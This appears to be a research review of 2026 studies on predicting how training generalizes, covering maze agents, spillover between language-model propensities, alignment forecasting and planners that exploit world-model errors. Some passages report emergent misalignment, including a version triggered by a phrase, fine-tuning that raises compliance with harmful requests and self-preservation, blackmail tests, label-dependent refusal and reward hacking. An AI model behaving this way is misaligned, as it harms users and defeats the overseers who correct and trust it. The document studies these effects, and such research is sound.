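In 2026, several groups of researchers tried to predict which goal a particular agent would pursue, based on its training. One group used small maze agents, and others used language models. A developer can't make this prediction from arguments over whether capabilities generalize further than alignment.

### Which object a maze agent prefers

Brown and Young trained each of their 298 maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve had a single goal, with one agent for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Another 96 went through a second stage of training with a red or black goal. The other 190 also had a worthless object in their training mazes.

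The tests used 24 objects, including two shapes that no agent had seen in training. The objects form 276 pairs, and each agent ran through 100 mazes for each pair. Brown and Young counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with the single score per object described earlier. An agent picks object A, with score V_A, over object B, with score V_B, with probability

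1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs, and the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. But the scores are based on the agent's own choices, so a developer couldn't have them before testing the agent.

Averaging the scores over all objects with a given feature shows which features the agents learned to prefer. Shape usually influenced them more than colour, as is common in convolutional networks, the type of image network these agents use. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The diamond shape had less influence, and an agent trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

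Goals learned early in training persisted, so an agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses favoured red more strongly than before, but favoured crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Reversing the order of two such stages could produce an agent with quite different preferences.

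### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers.

A list φ of ten zeros and ones describes each object, with one entry for each of four colours and six shapes. The ten numbers w describe the agent. The object's value to the agent is

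v = φ·Sw,

where S is a 10 × 10 "saliency matrix" that all agents share. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. To turn values into choices, the method takes e^v for each object and 1 for reaching nothing, then divides by the total.

Training on a goal φ means changing w to increase

J = p + τ·h(p).

Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) is the entropy of that outcome, which is highest when p is one half. The second term keeps p below 1. Each stage starts with the w from the previous stage. After simulating every agent, Brown and Young adjust S, τ and the common starting value of w until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. This gives 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents.

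When the maze contains only the goal, the gradient is

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so each step of a training stage moves w along the same straight line. The movement stops when v = 1/τ. The points where the goal has this value form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and Sᵀφ is perpendicular to it. A stage of training that runs to completion therefore moves w to the nearest point on the hyperplane, which is called a projection:

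w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ·Sw_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ.

Suppose there are only two features, red and cross, and S is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, so that crosses are more salient. With w = (w₁, w₂), redness is worth w₁, the cross shape is worth 2w₂, and a red cross is worth w₁ + 2w₂. If training stops when the goal, a red cross, is worth 5, the hyperplane is the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

An agent that starts at (0, 0) and trains on red crosses moves in the direction (1, 2) and meets the line at (1, 2). Redness is now worth 1 and the cross shape 4, so the agent will prefer a blue cross to a red ring.

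If an earlier stage, with a red goal of another shape, has left the agent at (3, 0), a red cross is already worth 3 and needs only 2 more. The squared length of (1, 2) is 5, so the update adds 2/5 × (1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8), and the agent ends at (3.4, 0.8). Redness has risen to 3.4, but the cross shape is worth only 1.6 instead of 4. A third feature, blue, would keep its value because the update has no component in its direction. Brown and Young saw the same patterns of persistence and inhibition in the mazes.

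The fitted matrix also reproduces the difference between crosses and diamonds. If training started from zero, a red cross would put about two thirds of the goal's value on its shape, while a red diamond would put 56% on its colour.

### How well the maze predictions work

The table compares the method with simpler versions. The figures are average Kullback–Leibler divergences between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better. The middle column shows results when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. The last column shows results when they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

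| Version | Held-out histories | Two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| All goals at once, ignoring their order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No influence of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Last goal only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's last goal is clearly not enough to predict its behaviour. The order of the goals matters less than the individual cases suggest, since ignoring it barely worsens predictions for held-out histories. Brown and Young also fitted feature values directly to each agent's observed choices, which took 2,980 numbers and gave 0.125. Their method, fitted to all the agents, uses 57 numbers and gets about 89% of the way from equal probabilities to that figure.

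On those same agents, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. The figure was 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded episodes where the agent reached neither object. Neither percentage comes from held-out agents, but the loss is only slightly higher on held-out histories, so overfitting is probably slight.

The experiments cover one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run per history. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it can't describe an agent that wants red rings but not other red objects or other rings. An extended version that included such combinations did slightly worse, though it left out the influence of one feature on another. The test mazes differed from the training mazes only in their objects, so navigation was familiar. The method predicts which goal a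 competent agent will pursue, but not whether the agent will stay competent.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can generalize along many more features than colour and shape, and narrow training can change them in surprising ways. The best-known example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security vulnerabilities, and the models began to behave badly in many unrelated areas (recounted in Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*). When the training data contained insecure code only after a trigger phrase, the misalignment also appeared only after the trigger.

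Hunter and colleagues studied such side effects for 24 propensities, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and risk-taking. They used four methods to strengthen one propensity at a time:

- a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait,
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt,
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and
- reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward.

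After strengthening one trait, they measured the spillover, which is the change in each other trait's score, in standard deviations. On average, spillover was about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait, but in some cases it was much larger. Supervised training on cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.84), and training them to claim sentience increased self-preservation (+1.10).

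The team tested several methods for predicting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and observed effects are in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with supervised spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
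| A system prompt for the trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from all other traits, same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

So the best predictor is an experiment on another model. Such an experiment is useful if the other model is cheaper to train, but it doesn't explain the effect. All three models also learned from the same examples, and an example meant to show cooperation may show other traits too. Hunter and colleagues can't say how much of the agreement comes from the examples and how much from the way models learn.

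The third row of the table is a reason to read the first with caution. The predictor in that third row ignores which trait the team targeted, yet it predicts spillover fairly well, because fine-tuning tends to shift a model in the same directions whatever the target. For Qwen3.5-9B, those directions closely match the difference between the model and its base version (a correlation of 0.88). Fine-tuning seems to undo part of the character that the developers trained into the model.

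Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions and test questions for every trait but saw no results. It forecast about as well without a theory as with the best theory the team suggested, so its forecasts provide little evidence about which theory is right.

Supervised and reinforcement training had different side effects even when they targeted the same trait. The best predictor of reinforcement learning's side effects was the same training on other models, at 0.63. The effect of B on A also predicted them well, at 0.56, but was nearly useless for supervised training. Developers who know the side effects of one training method therefore can't assume that another has the same ones. Each run used a single random seed, and some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap by definition.

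### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

Running every fine-tuning experiment on a second model is expensive. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict side effects from a model's internal activity before any value-specific training.

The team took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work. They trained separate copies of a model on 49 of these values and measured each copy on all 66, in scenarios where two values recommend different actions. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that training achieves. If a model's score for a value rises from 0.6 to 0.8, training has closed half of the remaining gap and the measure is 0.5. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the model has lost half of what it had and the measure is −0.5.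 They repeated this in eight setups, combining four base models with two training methods, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers).

A value can be represented using a set of answers that support it and a set that oppose it. A persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity on the two sets. A second representation is the direction in which a small training step towards the supporting answers would push that activity. If two values have vectors that point in similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other.

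The best of these activity-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing the written descriptions of the values reached 0.05. The highest possible score was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects are not. Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of text as vectors, did better when computed from sample answers than from descriptions. A value's name and definition evidently do little to predict what a model will learn from examples of it.

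Liu and colleagues also tested whether values with similar persona vectors make a more stable combination. They trained 64 models on six values each, then inserted an answer that violated those values into the conversation and asked the model to continue. Models whose values had more similar persona vectors stuck to those values more often (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions of the values had no clear relation to how often models stuck to them.

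Across the eight setups, the effects again depended greatly on the training. They correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 between different models given the same kind of training, but only at 0.58 to 0.69 between the two kinds of training. The two kinds also used different data and starting points, so the difference doesn't come from the learning algorithm alone.

### Forecasts from the training data

The third approach is to predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets the task of estimating the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given kind of misbehaviour more common. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Models answer 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind, 20 times per question. The misbehaviour counts as having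 emerged if bad answers increase significantly and by more than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

The test set is hard because none of its models or datasets appear in the forecaster's training. It has 426 cases, all with the five most capable models, and the misbehaviour emerged in about 22% of them.

The team's forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often this misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs,
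- how coherently the dataset pushes towards it, as rated by a language model that has inspected the data,
- the highest such rating for any of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour, and
- how often the target model gives bad answers before fine-tuning.

The regression relies almost entirely on the third number. Data that push strongly towards one kind of misbehaviour tend to produce other kinds too, as in emergent misalignment.

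The main score is AUROC, the probability that the forecaster ranks a randomly chosen case where misbehaviour emerged above one where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The forecaster scored 0.801. Leading language models that read a description of the case and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448. A model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.682.

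Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers raised its score to 0.785, so most of the gain came from having the right information. Its probabilities were still much less accurate than the regression's, with an average squared error of 0.206 against 0.134. Always answering 22% would have given an error of 0.17.

| Study | Test cases | Weaker predictor | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and colleagues | Pairs of traits in three models | Claude Opus 5.5: about 0.35 | Same training on other models: 0.71 |
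| Liu and colleagues | Pairs of values in eight setups | Written descriptions: 0.05 | Internal activity: 0.45 |
| Chen, Lee and colleagues | 426 cases with new models and new datasets | Prompted language models: 0.48–0.65 | Regression on four numbers: 0.80 |

The scores in the first two rows are rank correlations, where chance is 0, so they aren't comparable with the score in the third. The tests also differ in difficulty, because Liu and colleagues fitted nothing to the effects they predicted, while Hunter and colleagues' best predictor used the effects of the same training data on other models.

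Chen, Lee and colleagues gave some forecasters the results of other models fine-tuned on the same data. Their regression predicted better than these forecasters without using those results, which seems to conflict with Hunter and colleagues' finding. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no outcome hides the size of an effect, and the threshold for "yes" differs between models. The results given to forecasters also came from weaker models than the ones in the test.

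The forecasts predict answers to multiple-choice questions. They cover only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and kinds of misbehaviour that the forecaster already knows. When the team used the forecasts to help remove suspect examples from ordinary training data, the resulting models often gave fewer bad answers to the multiple-choice questions. In an audit based on open-ended conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

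### When the effect of training fades

OpenAI's study of midtraining found a similar gap between multiple-choice tests and behaviour. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 invented documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the systems behave badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three were then trained on the same mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

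The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about the same scenarios. The models trained on "good" and "bad" documents clearly differed on only two of the chat tests. The model with good documents was less inclined to blackmail, but the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model without documents on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, so that it later learns good behaviour more easily. On tests where the models acted as agents, all three did about equally well on average.

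Predictions of behaviour based on the documents would have been correct only in situations similar to those in the documents. The study covers one set of documents and one model, and OpenAI notes that adding documents earlier in training might have more lasting effects. Later training also mattered, since most chat scores improved during reinforcement learning.

### Choosing among policies a model already has

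A model may also contain several dispositions, and the reward may decide which one it shows. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that work this way. Each is close to a weighted mixture

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + … + w_N π_N(y|x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and each πᵢ a complete policy with its own behaviour on every kind of prompt.

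In the simplest version, every prompt is a school science question labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". A policy called Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and a policy called Bob does the reverse. Each gives its name at the start of its answer. After supervised training on equal numbers of answers from both policies, a small Gemma model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

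The team then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and under label B it fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were the same. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The model still had the knowledge to answer both sets.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the policies themselves stay fixed and training changes only their weights, through a softmax over adjustable scores. The score of policy i then changes at the rate

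wᵢ(rᵢ − R),

where rᵢ is its average reward on the training prompts and R is the average for the whole mixture. If Alice earns 0.6 under label A, Bob earns 0, and each has weight one half, then R = 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Behaviour under label B doesn't appear in the formula, so training favours Alice whatever she does there.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best reward goes to zero. They also prove that if two policies tie for the best reward and one starts with a larger weight, its lead grows as long as some third policy does worse. The second result applies to goal misgeneralization. Cheese-seeking and corner-seeking policies tie for the best reward in training, so under this model the one that was likelier at the start pulls further ahead.

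In another version, the labels were years, and each policy refused every question dated after its own cutoff. Training on questions from 2025 made the model answer those, and further training on 2026 questions made it answer those too, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Regular retraining on recent tasks would therefore fix each failure only after it appeared.

The team put these policies into the models on purpose, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces such mixtures. They do show that a forecaster who reads only the latest training data can miss important information. The forecaster couldn't learn from the questions with label A that the model will refuse under label B, because that information is in the earlier supervised data. The maze agents' preference for blue diamonds similarly came from an earlier stage of training.

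### Similarity predicts better than distance

None of these methods uses the form that a network's output takes far from its training data. Brown and Young's agents are plain ReLU networks without normalization, but the straight-line results apply as inputs grow ever larger, and none of these tests used such inputs. The drift towards the base model comes from changing the weights, although it may look like a return to an average answer.

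The methods that work best rely on records of how similar systems responded to similar training. Brown and Young needed hundreds of trained agents to fit their matrix, and Chen, Lee and colleagues trained their forecaster on more than 2,000 cases. Persona vectors don't need such records, but they predict less accurately. Asking a language model for its opinion works poorly, even when the question is about the model itself.

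One part of the theory of extrapolation does reappear, though. In latent policy gradients, an agent that starts from zero and trains on a goal φ gives another object φ′ the value

(1/τ) · k(φ′, φ) / k(φ, φ), with k(φ′, φ) = φ′·SSᵀφ.

A very wide network that learns a single example x₁ with label y₁ has the average output

y₁ · Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁),

where Θ is the neural tangent kernel. The two formulas have the same form. In both, training on one thing affects another in proportion to their similarity, and the features that the system responds to determine what counts as similar. Liu and colleagues' comparison of training directions rests on the same idea.

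Brown and Young fitted their similarities to the agents' behaviour, whereas the kernel comes from the network itself. If researchers could calculate the matrix SSᵀ from a network before testing it, they could predict its preferences without training hundreds of similar agents.

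## How planners fail when their world model is wrong

A planner uses a world model learned from training data, and that model extrapolates outside the data like any other network. The planner may compare thousands of plans and choose the one with the best predicted outcome, so a few predictions that are far too favourable can decide what it does. Choosing a plan or policy because the world model overestimates how well it will do is called model exploitation.

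### The cross-entropy method

Suppose a robot has to bring about the scene shown in a goal image. Many current world models predict latent states rather than the pixels of future images. An encoder network turns each image into a latent state, which is a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. To evaluate a plan, the planner runs the predictor once per action, feeding each predicted state back in. The plan's predicted cost is the distance between the last predicted state and the latent state of the goal image.

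Actions such as forces and distances are real numbers, so the planner can't try every sequence. The cross-entropy method, or CEM, samples them instead. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) describes a typical version:

1. Start with a bell-shaped distribution over action sequences, in which every action has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw 300 sequences from it.
3. Compute the predicted cost of each one with the world model.
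4. Keep the 10 cheapest and fit a new distribution to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 15 rounds in total, then carry out the first action of the best sequence.

For example, suppose a plan is a single number, the distance to move along a line, and the goal is 2 metres to the right. In the first round, the planner samples −1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, and keeps the two closest to the goal, 0.9 and 1.5. In the second round, it samples from a distribution centred on their mean, 1.2. The best of these samples will mostly lie to the right of 1.2, so the mean moves towards 2.

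The world model affects only the predicted costs. But if the model wrongly predicts that an odd sequence of actions ends at the goal, CEM keeps that sequence and draws more like it in the next round.

### Why selection favours overrated plans

A plan can have a high predicted value because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value from 1,000 plans, whose true values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each prediction is the plan's true value plus an independent error from the same distribution, so the predictions have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the highest prediction averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. True values and errors vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the highest prediction. The chosen plan's true value therefore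 averages about 2.3, half of what the model predicts, even though the model's errors average zero over all the plans. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

In this example, searching longer still leads the planner to a better plan, although it also overestimates that plan's value by more. When it picks the plan with the highest predicted value out of a million, the predicted value is about 6.9 and the actual value is about 3.4.

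Searching longer can make the chosen plan worse if some of the model's rare errors are larger than any real gain. Suppose one plan in 100,000 takes the model outside its training data, where it predicts a value of 10 for a plan whose true value is −5. A search through 1,000 plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan, but a search through a million almost certainly includes one, and the planner chooses it because its predicted value is the highest.

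You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on how much a planner can lose. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u and D̂(u) its predicted cost. The planner picks û, which has the lowest predicted cost, while u* has the lowest true cost. If prediction and truth never differ by more than g for any plan the planner considers, then

D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g,

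so the chosen plan costs at most 2g more than the best one. But g is the largest error over all candidate plans, and training reduces the average error on recorded data. Once candidates lead outside the training support, the average error can be zero while g is arbitrarily large.

The direction of an error also matters. If the model overestimates the cost of a bad plan, the planner still avoids it. Overestimating the cost of the best plan can make the planner miss it. But there are many bad plans, and underestimating the cost of any one of them can make the planner choose it. You et al. call such underestimates "holes".

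When world models trained for two simulated tasks were each used with a CEM planner, their prediction loss on held-out data had almost no relation to how often the planner succeeded (a rank correlation of 0.024). Accuracy on the states that the planner's own plans reached was more strongly correlated with success (0.62), though this figure is rough because there were only three training runs per setting.

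In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained a model of a simulated chemical reactor on data from ordinary controllers, then used it to search for valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The resulting plan changed the valve settings abruptly. When they applied it to the simulated reactor, the outcome was far from what the model predicted, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals.

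Boney and colleagues argue that a more efficient search is more likely to exploit errors in the model. On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the cross-entropy method (CEM) earned an average return of 10,955, but a gradient-based planner using the same models failed completely. On a simple pole-balancing task, neither planner exploited the model, which had become accurate after a few trials.

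### When longer planning makes plans worse

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often a search finds a working plan and then gives it up for one that fails. They used three sets of published world models: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. The DINO-WM models, introduced in *DINO-WM* (2024), predict features of future images.

In the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, an agent must move from one room to another through a door. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one latent state per block. The standard CEM planner draws 300 plans in each of 30 iterations, keeps the best 30, and returns the mean of its final distribution. Tian and colleagues also ran the current plan in the simulator after every iteration, always from the same starting point.

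On 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 search iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the plans' actual cost rose after iteration 11. The declines in success rate were much smaller with LeWM, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it does not, by analogy with images optimised to fool a classifier. Among the problems a planner solves at some iteration, its adversarial rate is the share that its final plan fails to solve. They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some use MPPI, which averages sampled plans, giving more weight to those with better predicted outcomes.

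| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
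| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Long searches often end in adversarial plans. Even with DINO-WM, the rate ranges from 0% to 68% depending on the task and planner. The two 0% results each come from about 50 problems, so the true rates could be a few percent.

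The adversarial rate can look worse than the overall decline because it counts a problem as solved if any one of the 30 plans worked. A planner whose plans barely succeed or barely fail will therefore lose some problems by chance. On Cube with CEM, the adversarial rate is 16%, although the success rate fell only four percentage points from its peak.

The Wall result also has an unusual cause, an error in DINO-WM's published training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels record only one. The model learned both, so it predicts only half the true change in position for each action. The adversarial plans exploit this by using actions that are too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, CEM's final success rate rose to 82% and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. Before the correction, the model's loss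 on held-out data was normal because those data contain the same error.

### Detecting and repairing adversarial plans

A planner could in principle check whether a plan is adversarial before carrying it out. On problems that CEM had already solved, Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores could separate later plans that still worked from those that failed. They report AUROC, where chance is 0.5.

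| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Distance from the training data is often a useful warning sign, but it can fail here because the planner searches for plans whose predicted end state looks like the goal. The detector measures only that predicted state, and the plan's real outcome may be unfamiliar. On Cube, 95% of adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

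Limiting every action to the training range raised the final success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, only 3% of actions were outside that range, and the limit left the adversarial rate at 16%. The planner had combined actions within the range into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues' repair, the round-trip check, compares a plan's actions with the movement the model predicts for them. They train a small network on real data to take two consecutive latent states and estimate the sum of the five actions between them. The planner applies this network to its predicted states and penalizes the plan if the estimated sums differ from the planned ones. The network estimates sums because two states don't reveal the separate actions. For example, moving 1 unit and then 2 ends in the same place as moving 2 and then 1. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums almost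 perfectly, but a network trained to predict single actions did no better than always guessing their average.

With the check, CEM's final success rate on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Success rose from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.81 on TwoRoom. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 0.56 to 0.94. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time.

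Another measurement helps explain both the failure and the repair. Tian and colleagues compared the differences in predicted cost among candidate plans in the same iteration with the differences in true cost. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. (In the example with 1,000 plans, the share is 50%.) As the search narrows, the remaining candidates probably differ less in quality, so the model's errors affect their ranking more. With the check, the share was still 80% at iteration 20.

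The check is not a general safeguard. It did not significantly improve planners with low adversarial rates, and their success often fell, for example from 1.00 to 0.92 on PointMaze and from 0.67 to 0.52 on PushT with JEPA-WM. It could also miss errors where the predicted movement matches the actions, such as a predicted step through a solid wall.

*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Actions can be easy to infer from a model's predicted transitions even if the same relation between actions and transitions doesn't hold in real data. Tian and colleagues reduce this risk by training their network on real transitions.

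### What theory says about exploitable models

These experiments can't show whether a better world model would remove the problem altogether. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) addresses this with a formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true dynamics, and J′(π) its expected total reward under the world model. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

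J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

In other words, the world model reverses the order of at least two policies. This definition is broader than the everyday sense of exploitation because it doesn't require a planner to choose the worse policy.

By the main theorem, a pair of models is exploitable if the set of policies contains some policy together with all sufficiently similar ones, neither model rates all policies equally, and the two models do not rank all policies identically.

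The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If a change improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists in a small region, the direction of improvement is the same under both models throughout that region. Because expected reward is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies. The two models then rank all policies identically, which the conditions rule out.

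The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title. It shows that if two rankings of the policies differ, they must reverse at least one pair and cannot differ only in their ties. It does not show that the reversed policies differ much in value, that a planner will consider them, or that it will choose the worse one. The result also applies to sets of only nearly optimal policies, but if every policy in the set is within ε of the best true value, choosing the wrong one lowers the true value by at most ε. The proof covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, so it does not directly apply to the continuous tasks above.

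Reward hacking is defined in almost the same way, except that the dynamics are fixed and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is also unavoidable on large sets of policies. But they also proved that, for nearly any finite set, a designer can find a proxy reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. World models have no such guarantee, because total reward depends linearly on the reward function but not on the transition probabilities.

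The counterexample behind this contrast has three policies: one earns the full reward in every state, one earns nothing, and one earns the reward in only one of two states. Every world model ranks them in the same, correct order. No world model is therefore exploitable, even though none can rank the policies differently without reversing a pair. So the missing guarantee does not mean that every finite set of policies is risky.

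To say something about the size of a reversal, the paper calls a pair of models ε-exploitable if each prefers a different policy by more than ε. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

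H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps.

In the worst case behind this formula, a policy earns 1 at every step forever under one model, but under the other it has a 1% chance per step of falling into a state with no further reward. With an effective horizon of 11, its value is 11 under the first model and 10 under the second. If the models reversed two policies by more than 1, the value of at least one policy would have to differ by more than 1 between the models, which is impossible at this horizon.

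Real reversals can be much smaller than the bound. In the paper's two exploitable examples, with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals among the policies compared are 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds are 8.79 and 8.52. The formula requires the worst error over all states and actions, which is rarely known for a neural network. Outside the training support, δ could be close to 1, and the safe horizon would then be only 1 + ε.

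### An accurate model with the wrong objective

A planner can also fail with a perfect world model, if a better score does not mean progress towards the goal. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator. Their planner controlled a simulated robot arm. It predicted five steps ahead, chose the plan that came closest to the target, took one step and planned again. When the target was five steps away, it succeeded 92% of the time. When the target was twenty steps away, it succeeded only 41% of the time, although every prediction was exact. With a learned model, its success rate at that distance was 40%.

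But getting closer is not always progress. To pick up an object, the gripper may first have to move away to get into position. A planner that plans only five steps ahead scores this detour as a setback.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) found a more extreme case using LeWM on TwoRoom. The planner looked only 25 steps ahead, and the predictor was still fairly accurate at 75 steps, where its error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. But the distance between latent states stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart, and fell slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from the goal could therefore lower its objective, the latent distance to the goal, by moving farther away. In 26 of 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

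Singh then changed only the planner's cost function. A small network learned from recorded episodes to estimate how many steps separate two images, and the planner minimised this estimate. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%. With the straight-line distance between positions as the cost, success was 88%. Straight-line distance doesn't account for the wall between the rooms, whereas the learned cost was 24% higher for pairs of positions with the wall between them than for equally distant pairs without it.

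With another set of trained weights, whose predictor was less accurate, the learned cost raised success only from 14% to 34%, while straight-line distance reached 70%. The learned cost is itself a neural network, and the inaccurate predictions took it outside its training data. Singh tested one environment and one training run per model, so these results show that a bad objective can be the main problem, but not how often it is.

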